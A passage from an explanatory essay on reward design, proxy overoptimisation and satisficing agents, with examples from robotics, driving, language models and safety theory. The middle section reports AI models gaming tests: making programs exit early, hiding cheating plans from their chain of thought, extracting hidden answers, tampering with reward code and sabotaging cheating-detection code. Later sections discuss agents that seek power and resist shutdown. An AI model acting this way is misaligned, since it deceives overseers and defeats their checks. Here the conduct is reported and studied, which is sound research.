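An engineer can discuss 7 centimetres of clearance more easily than a reward weight of 0.06, and can read many of the joint limits from the robot's specification. The constraints also carried over well to other machines. Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one for torque, though they also adjusted a few constraint limits to the robot's size. When they doubled the torque or smoothness weight in Raibo's reward, the robot still met every constraint.

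This is optimisation under constraints, which normally pushes a machine up to its limits. Kim and colleagues' program instead adds a penalty that grows steeply as the robot approaches a limit, though the designer still has to choose a setting that determines how close it can get. The limit on how fast Raibo's feet could slide was 0.2 metres a second. They slid at 0.15 with the setting Kim and colleagues chose, and at 0.07 with it ten times lower. With it ten times higher, the feet reached the limit, and the robot's unwanted body movements exceeded their own limit by more than a quarter.

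Rewards for humanoid robots have often had 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which found a much shorter list sufficient for two commercial models. Even a short list depends on what the engineer can measure. A simulator gives a robot's exact speed, but measuring a real humanoid's speed requires outside cameras or a carefully calibrated estimate. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) therefore uses a reward that needs only the robot's own motion sensor, which detects acceleration and rotation. In simulation, two humanoids learned to walk using this reward from 14 minutes of experience.

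### What driving rewards say about crashes

A reward function for driving has to specify how bad a crash is relative to other outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They could calculate what the reward implied about risk for nine of the ten.

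They began by comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. This can easily happen when a car earns reward for progress. If it earns 10 points a kilometre and loses 40 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while staying parked earns nothing.

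For a reward that does prefer the parked car, Knox and colleagues calculated the risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the chance of arriving safely, then

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes).

If the penalty in the example rises to 450 points, a crash halfway scores −400 and a safe arrival scores 100, so the expected gain and loss are equal when p is 0.8. The reward favours driving as long as the car arrives safely more than four times for every crash, which means crashing less than about once every 45 kilometres. If a regulator wanted at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 5 million points.

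Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the rewards came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the others were for research, not for cars on sale. But the researchers who designed the rewards probably did not mean to treat a crash every few kilometres as acceptable.

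Small crash penalties had a practical purpose. A learning car crashes constantly at first, and if each crash subtracts millions of points, it may learn only to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded ways of driving rather than results, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These rewards can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no safety standard that defines safety in a form designers could use in a reward.

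### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Like the engineers who tuned Kalman's regulator, they used a satisficing search to choose what the machine would optimise.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well this works by asking 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for a simple simulated creature. The creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or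 fed and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for every step on which the creature was fed would have been correct, and all the learning programs could have learned from it. But 97 per cent of participants added hints, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant gave a reward of 1 per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. Suppose food and water are three steps apart. On a successful trip from the water, the creature takes three steps to reach the food, eats for about ten steps, and takes three steps back while hungry and thirsty. It earns about 1.5 + 10 − 0.15 = 11.35 in 16 steps. Staying at the water earns at most 0.5 a step, or 8 over the same period, so the creature should go and eat.

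At the greatest distance, nine steps, a successful trip earns a reward of about 14 in 28 steps, and staying at the water earns nearly the same. But the creature has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty, so the best policy is now to stay at the water and never eat.

Most participants ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants submitted a reward that did much worse with at least one standard learning program than another reward they had tried. In one comparison, the same four reward values led to 232,055 fed steps during training with one program and 107 with another. A reward that seems good may therefore suit only the program the designer used.

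Participants had an hour and worked on one toy problem, so the study cannot give an error rate for professional engineers. It shows that people with relevant training can get four numbers wrong. Designing rewards by trial and error is common. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward that way.

### Measuring the gap between proxy and goal

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models usually base the reward on human judgements. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops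 being a good one when people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised a language model against one of them, and checked the results with the gold model.

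They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As a measure of optimisation they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the original model's average gold score is zero, the gold score after optimisation fits these formulas:

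Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the optimised answers are no better than the original ones. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table shows best-of-n with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

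| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Someone who saw only the proxy score would keep adding answers, because the highest of 60,000 scores is almost always above the highest of 147. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

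Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, the model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true score and the noise have equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops. The same applies to picking the fastest of many simulated robots when the simulator makes random errors.

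Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping the training early. (Researchers have since proposed AI agents with built-in limits on how hard they optimise.)

Developers can now also train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, when another language model, GPT-4, judges the answers. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that includes the amount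 of preference data collected. It accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. All three studies use one model to judge another, so none of them measures the further gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

In the mid-2020s developers began to rely heavily on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Tests avoid a reward model's bias towards long answers, but they are still a proxy. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make programs exit early, so that tests counted as passed without running. The plan often appeared in the model's chain of thought, the working that it writes before answering. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model continued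 to cheat but stopped mentioning the plan.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in finished models. In June 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that one reason for the difference might be that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

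A year later, cheating made a standard measurement almost useless. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate versions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

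| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first row shows the result of METR's usual method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, that result puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the figure in the last row equals almost seven weeks of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term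 trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR also warns that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. It would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

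### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

GPT-5.6 Sol received no reward in METR's tests, because training was over, so its cheating raises a question about what training produces. In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that a system trained on a reward wants that reward.

His argument starts from what the training program does. In a simple version, after the agent takes action a in situation s, the program changes the network's settings θ by

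Δθ = η G ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses a, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes a more likely, G is the return that followed, and η is a small step size. The return only sets the size of the change and its direction: a positive return makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The network need not contain any representation of reward, and it can run perfectly well when nobody calculates one. Turner concluded that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought, and that whether the agent comes to care about reward itself is a separate question.

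An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) supports the distinction. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had earned nearly the maximum reward in training without learning to seek the coin, so even a perfectly written reward would not have guaranteed that it learned the right goal.

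Other experiments show that systems can learn to pursue the reward itself. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery. They then gave it access, for the first time, to the code that calculated its reward. Although these conditions were designed to encourage tampering, the model rewrote the code to raise its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials. A model not trained on these tasks never did so in 100,000 trials.

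Whether a trained system optimises anything depends partly on how its makers build it. AlphaZero explicitly searches through possible moves every time it plays. Some networks plan without such a search, though others may have learned only a large collection of good reactions. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a strong chess network, running without any external search, represents its likely later moves and uses them to choose the current one. This finding does not show what such a network would optimise outside chess.

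Language models are harder to classify, because a habit of passing tests by any means and a desire for high scores would both lead to the cheating that METR saw. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on things other than the reward. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In one test, it tried in 12 per cent of attempts to sabotage research code for detecting cheating. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model earned the same rewards and cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

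## AI agents that aim for enough, from 2011

Reward hacking can be addressed with a better measure, but some AI safety researchers have instead tried to design agents that stop at an adequate score. Their main concern is future systems that could outwit the people in charge of them.

### The appeal of a reachable target

A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the hospital tells a very capable maximiser to make as many deliveries as possible. Every extra robot, lift and charging point would allow a few more deliveries, so the agent always gains by acquiring another. It also gains by preventing the staff from switching it off, since it can't make deliveries while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of a machine that turns everything within its reach into paper clips.

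Capping the score solves only part of the problem. If the agent earns nothing for deliveries beyond 90 a day, it can still increase its chance of making 90. One spare robot might raise that chance from 99 per cent to 99.9, and a second might raise it to 99.99, so the agent has a reason to acquire both. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 per cent can accept any plan with at least that chance of making 90 deliveries, including one that uses only the robots it already has.

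### Armstrong's objection

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, published a short online essay called "Satisficers want to become maximisers". He considered a satisficer that can rewrite its own program, and so could turn itself into a maximiser with the same goal. Measured by that goal, the maximiser's expected result would be at least as good as the satisficer's. If the satisficer could reach its aspiration level, the maximiser could too, so becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan for the satisficer. This plan may also be easier to find than a detailed delivery schedule, because the maximiser would work out the details.

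The essay's title overstates its argument. A satisficer treats all acceptable plans as equally good, so it neither prefers to become a maximiser nor has any reason to avoid becoming one. Its designer cannot tell which acceptable plan it will find first. Forbidding the agent to change its own program would not be enough, since it could write a second program that maximises. The designer would have to foresee every way the agent could delegate the maximising.

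The weakness comes from satisficing itself, which sets a minimum but doesn't limit how far the agent exceeds it or how the agent does so. Later proposals try to fix this by controlling where the agent's plans come from or by adding an upper limit.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent called the quantiliser in 2016. The designer first chooses a "base distribution" over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each action in the same situation. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fixed fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of them at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

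Suppose hospital porters are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 delivery plans. One plan would block a fire exit with disastrous results, but the scoring leaves out fire exits, and this plan gets the highest score. A porter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it, while a maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so its chance is 1 in 100.

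The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser raises the probability of an action to at most γ(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The sum is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. If that is 0.001, choosing from the top 10 per cent causes an expected harm of at most 0.01. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, or why. (Best-of-n sampling from a language model has a similar limit. An answer can win only if it is among the n drawn, so sampling makes it at most n times as likely.)

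The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If people often do harm in some situation, the quantiliser may do ten times as much. The bound also assumes that an action is equally harmful whoever takes it. One investor who sells some shares does little damage, but 10,000 copies of an agent that all sell at once could cause a crash. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a simple model of this kind, in which no single agent can push a measure past the point at which more of it does harm, but several agents together can.

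Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Over 100 decisions, a limit of 0.01 each adds up to 1. The problem is worse if a disaster requires a particular series of actions. Suppose it requires five, and a person takes each with a probability of 1 per cent, and so takes all five once in 10 billion times. An agent that quantilises each step separately could take each with a probability of 10 per cent, and all five once in 100,000 times. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once. But the agent then picks only from the best tenth of the plans that people would make, which may not be much better than asking a competent person.

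A quantiliser partly answers Armstrong's objection. If one person in a million would respond to a task by building a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will do so at most one time in 100,000. The risk is higher if the base distribution comes from AI programmers, who are more likely to build maximisers.

### Keeping totals inside a range

A quantiliser still favours higher scores, but *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that does not. Its user chooses one or more measures and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. With a single measure, this set is a range with a lower and upper limit.

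Suppose the hospital wants its robot to make between 40 and 50 more deliveries in a shift. If the robot starts down a quiet corridor, its expected total can be anywhere from 10 to 30, depending on what it does later. If it starts down the main corridor, its expected total can be anywhere from 80 to 100. The designer prefers the quiet corridor because fewer people use it.

The program slides the target range down until it fits what the quiet corridor allows, which gives 20 to 30. Separately, it slides the target range up until it fits what the main corridor allows, which gives 80 to 90. If the robot takes the quiet corridor with probability 2/3 and the main one with probability 1/3, the weighted average of the two new ranges is 40 to 50, as the hospital wanted. The program gives the preferred action the highest probability that still produces this average.

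If the robot takes the quiet corridor, its target becomes 20 to 30. Suppose the corridor is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and the robot makes no deliveries before it finds out. Its expected number of deliveries is then 20 to 40 if the corridor is clear and 0 to 20 if it is blocked. The corridor allowed a range of 10 to 30, and the middle of the robot's target, 25, is three-quarters of the way up that range. The program therefore places the middle of each new target three-quarters of the way up the new range, at 35 if the corridor is clear and 15 if it is blocked. The new targets are 30 to 40 and 10 to 20, which average 20 to 30. If a target is too wide to fit, the program narrows it. The program repeats these two steps until the shift ends.

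Dima and colleagues proved that this procedure keeps the expected totals inside the set if the set contains totals the agent can achieve, the agent's model of the world is correct and finite, and the agent never returns to an earlier situation. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves and results. The proof covers averages rather than single shifts. A robot that makes 90 deliveries in half its shifts and none in the other half also has an expected total of 45.

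When there are several measures, the user can set limits instead of weights, as in ordinary satisficing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each.

The agent can usually choose any of many actions as its preferred one, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety. The agent can favour actions that make its totals less variable, or that resemble what people do in the same job. It can also avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. When each action has only one possible result, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A robot with a master key therefore scores higher than one that can open only the medicine store.

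Dima and colleagues advise against always choosing the action with the best safety score, since that would again be maximisation. They prefer to choose at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked. They also regard choosing at random among adequate actions as a safety measure, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

The upper limit answers part of Armstrong's objection, because a robot that turned itself into a delivery maximiser would exceed 50 deliveries. But the robot could still satisfy the limit on average if, with a probability of 45 per cent, it started a maximiser that makes 100 deliveries, and otherwise did nothing. Only the extra safety criteria count against such a plan, and nobody has proved that they would always prevent it. The paper supports its method with proofs and numerical experiments, but the method has not yet been shown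 to work in a real robot.

### A learning rule with a target

An agent often has to learn what its actions are worth. Researchers at Tokyo Denki University have developed a satisficing rule for this, which they call risk-sensitive satisficing. The agent gives each action the value

I = (n/N)(m − S),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action, N is its total number of trials, m is the action's average reward so far and S is the aspiration level. It then takes the action with the highest value. The value is the action's share of the trials multiplied by its surplus over the target, or by its shortfall if m is below S.

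The rule makes the agent favour unfamiliar actions when it is falling short of its target and familiar ones when it is meeting it. Suppose it has tried one action seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. If the target is 0.7, both averages fall short, and the values are −2.1/9 and −0.2/9, so the agent takes the less familiar action. If the target is 0.3, both averages exceed it, and the values are 0.7/9 and 0.6/9, so the agent takes the more familiar action, even though its average is lower.

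Suppose two actions have true averages of 0.7 and 0.5, and the target is 0.6. Each trial of the better action adds 0.1, on average, to its total surplus, n(m − S), while each trial of the worse action subtracts 0.1 from its own. The agent therefore settles on the better action.

If the target is 0.8, an action's total falls each time the agent takes it, by 0.1 for the better action and 0.3 for the worse. The agent always takes the action with the higher total, so it keeps switching and the totals stay about level. It takes the better action three times out of four. Its average reward is 0.65, which is 0.05 a trial less than the better action gives, and this loss continues for as long as it runs. A higher target makes the agent less selective. At a target of 1, it takes the better action only five times out of eight.

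*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* proves that if at least one action beats the target, the agent eventually takes only actions that do. These need not be the best. With a target of 0.4, for example, the agent could settle on the action that averages 0.5. The paper also argues that the agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not always taking the best action, stays finite if the target lies midway between the average rewards of the two best actions. This argument uses approximations that the paper describes as not strict, although simulations agreed with it. Regret normally grows without limit, but here the target gives the agent useful information.

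*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) combines the rule with a neural network that estimates rewards from the details of each situation. The researchers tested this version on artificial data and on sensor readings from the space shuttle. It had lower regret than every rival on both, averaged over 100 runs of 10,000 choices. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because the researchers tried several ways of estimating an action's share of the trials and used the one that worked best, and they knew the ideal target for the artificial data.

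In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) studied targets that are too high. They ran 1,000 simulations with eight actions and drew each action's chance of success at random. When the target was midway between the two best actions, the original rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing method. When the target was 1, the rule never settled on an action, and its regret grew steadily.

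A version that lowers its own target did better than SAT-UCB+, even when the target started at 1. As evidence builds up against the other actions, the program moves the target closer to the best average so far. Suppose the best action has averaged 0.7 and the only other action 0.5. After ten trials of the worse action, the program lowers the target from 1 to about 0.84, and after 50 trials to about 0.703. At that target, the agent takes the better action about 78 times for every trial of the other. Shinriki and colleagues point out that the proof of finite regret does not cover a moving target.

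These researchers want agents that learn quickly. They do not present the rule as protection against dangerous AI, but their results matter for safety because a robot with an impossible target would keep retrying actions that had already failed, perhaps with people nearby.

### Minimum standards for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models that have to meet several standards at once, such as being helpful and harmless. Its method, SITAlign, works while the model generates text, so developers do not have to retrain it. They choose one reward to maximise and set a minimum for each of the others.

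A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, SITAlign samples ten candidates for the next token. For each one, it estimates how the finished answer would score on every reward, and it makes the candidates with better scores more likely to be chosen. A secondary reward affects the choice only if the answer might otherwise fall below that reward's minimum. A further term penalises choices that stray too far from what the model would normally write.

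The researchers first checked whether a minimum made sense. They sorted answers by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0, and used GPT-4 to label which were harmless. It labelled over 90 per cent of those scoring −12 or more as harmless, so the researchers treated −12 as good enough. Nearly one in ten of the answers that met this minimum could still be harmful.

They then compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximises a weighted combination of rewards. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 against one from a baseline model. The "win-tie rate" is the share of answers that did at least as well as the baseline's. SITAlign had to reach 50 per cent on the secondary reward. Its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than MOD's when the secondary reward was harmlessness, and about 10 per cent higher when it was humour. In a third test, SITAlign wrote better summaries while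 meeting a minimum for faithfulness to the original text.

MOD scored higher on the secondary rewards in all three tests. It traded helpfulness for more harmlessness than SITAlign's minimum required, and different weights might have narrowed the gap. Whether SITAlign's answers were better overall depends on how much the extra harmlessness matters. When the researchers raised the minimum for harmlessness, helpfulness fell, while the harmlessness win-tie rate rose slightly and then levelled off. This supports their view that raising a secondary reward beyond a certain level brings little benefit.

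SITAlign is closer to optimisation under constraints than to Simon's satisficing, because it maximises the main reward instead of stopping at a good-enough level. If the model for that reward has flaws, SITAlign can exploit them. The paper leaves open whether satisficing would reduce this over-optimisation.

### Power-seeking without maximising

The case for satisficing assumes that agents tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off because they maximise. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many other ways of choosing have the same tendency. They count an agent as seeking power when it moves to situations that keep more options open.

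Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player's character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values one of these three outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. The values can be assigned in six ways, and death is worth the most in only two of them, so a maximiser survives under the other four.

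A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 has a two in three chance of survival, the same as the maximiser. Under four assignments, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the agent dies half the time. Under the other two, it always survives. With 99 ways to survive and one way to die, both agents would survive 99 per cent of the time, because most of the outcomes they might accept require them to be alive.

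Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. They proved that if every setting that leads to the small set has n distinct variants that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. An agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. But people want AI systems they can direct to many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable.

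The theorem counts all the variants of a setting equally, whereas developers choose a system's goals and training deliberately. A tendency across possible settings is therefore weak evidence about any one system. Staying alive in Pac-Man is also very different from taking control of a hospital, and the theorem does not establish how much power an agent would seek.

Quantilisers have a more specific defence. If people would seize control of the lifts in one case out of 1,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so in at most one case out of 100, whatever goal it has. Changing its goal cannot make it likely to seize the lifts, so it is not retargetable towards that action. This defence depends entirely on the base distribution, so a quantiliser that started from completely random actions would not have it. Dima and colleagues' agent can also count a large number of possible futures against an action,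 which discourages the behaviour that Turner and Tadepalli describe.

### The cost of holding back

Developers may reject these designs because they perform worse. The trade-off is easy to calculate for a quantiliser if the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution. The table is based on an assumed expected harm of 0.001 from ordinary actions, where 1 means disaster is certain.

| Fraction of actions kept | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Limit on expected harm |
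|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in the fraction raises the score by less than the previous cut and makes the limit on harm ten times weaker. The last row offers no protection. A quantiliser kept to the first row for safety gives up most of what makes a very capable AI system attractive, such as its ability to find plans that no person would think of.

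In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) favoured methods that do not require a model to aim for less. They thought it plausible that very powerful systems would exist by 2030. They noted that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, so they concentrated on measures that developers can easily add to current training methods. Their first line of defence is to train a model with good goals, using AI systems to help people judge its work. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, in case the training fails.

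Defenders of limited optimisation can reply that the table measures performance by the score, which is only a proxy. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that optimising a proxy too hard can make the results worse, so an agent that holds back to some extent may lose nothing its users value. This reply is weaker where the score is accurate, as in chess, but a chess program can do little damage by playing its best. A developer could reserve the limits for tasks where the score is doubtful and mistakes are harmful.

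Competition makes even a small loss of performance hard to accept, because a company that limits its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. Shah and colleagues similarly worry that competition could lead companies to cut back on safety measures in general, and they call for wider agreement on standards to prevent this.

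## What the formula leaves out: critics on the choices behind an optimum

A satisficing agent still needs somebody to decide what counts as enough, and for whom. Russell Ackoff held in the 1970s that no calculation could make an analyst neutral about such choices. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, go through an optimisation step by step and point out where people make these choices. They call optimisation a powerful tool and don't want to abolish it, but they argue that calculating a decision doesn't make it ethically neutral.

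### From the street to the model

Laufer and colleagues divide the process into four steps. Suppose a company wants to send robots along public pavements to deliver groceries.

1. Modelling. The company picks an objective, such as the shortest average delivery time. It also picks the decision variables, such as each robot's route and speed, and the constraints, such as a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour. By making speed a variable, it assumes that it has the right to decide how fast machines move among pedestrians.
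2. Measuring. The company decides what to record and how. It may assume that each pavement has a fixed width, although residents put their bins out on Tuesdays.
3. Computing. The exact problem is often too hard, so engineers solve an easier one or accept an answer that is nearly the best.
4. Applying. The company puts the answer to use, on the assumption that what is best in the model is right for the street.

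The company then collects new data and plans again, so each answer influences the next.

### What can go wrong on the pavement

Laufer and colleagues identify six problems that people may neglect, beginning with values that the modeller leaves out or puts in the wrong place. As an example of an omission, they describe a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The managers may not have known about the conditions, or they may have known and kept quiet. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell carelessness from malice by reading it. Likewise, nobody could tell from the grocery company's formula whether its engineers had forgotten people on crutches or decided to ignore them. A value can also do harm when it is the only objective. For example, a car optimised only for safety would stay parked.

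Modellers can also treat linked decisions as separate. A city might choose its road tolls first and then decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars, although each choice affects the other. If one team at the grocery company sets the robots' speed and another sets their number, neither may notice that a speed people tolerate from five robots is unbearable from 50. Modellers can make the same mistake with decisions taken at different times. PredPol, an American program, told police where to patrol on the basis of past crime records. More patrols in a district can produce more recorded crime there, which leads to still more patrols. The same could happen with grocery robots if the company sends them wherever orders were highest last month. Faster deliveries there bring in more orders, while districts without robots never generate enough orders to be sent any.

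Many optimisation models have a single decision-maker, but on a street many people make decisions. Laufer and colleagues compare a company board that pays its spare earnings to investors with one that includes union representatives and might raise wages instead. Pedestrians have no seat on the grocery company's board and no contract with it. The choice of model also determines who controls whom. The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* describes an imaginary office worker whose first priority of the day is to get the incentives in an app adjusted so that the company's couriers speed up. In the robots' route planner, a pedestrian is a moving obstacle. If people jump aside for a robot that does not slow down, the planner records a faster trip, and the company has no reason to make the robot slow down for them.

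Even random measurement errors cause trouble. Investors who used Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio sometimes did worse than if they had split their money equally, because the method favours assets with overestimated returns. Similarly, picking the fastest of many simulated robots favours those whose speed the simulator overestimates. Other errors consistently go in one direction. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a type of program that American health systems apply to about 200 million people a year to decide who needs extra care. The program they examined predicted patients' future costs rather than how ill they were. Black patients had cost less due to having less access to care, so they got lower scores than equally ill white patients. A robot company that counts its emergency stops as near-misses would similarly fail to count a blind man who has given up using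 the street because of its robots.

The computing step can fail too. Engineers often "relax" a problem by also allowing some answers that the original forbids. The best answer to the relaxed problem may be one of these, such as a route over a kerb that the robot cannot climb. Other methods find an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best. A method published in 1976 plans a round trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, but only if each leg measures the same in both directions. If the company measures each leg by battery use and the town is hilly, the guarantee no longer holds, because driving uphill uses more power than driving down. A manager who calls the trip "nearly optimal" may then be badly wrong.

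The sixth problem is that people use the word "optimal" to justify what they do. This problem and the treatment of values as constraints need more space.

### The bare minimum

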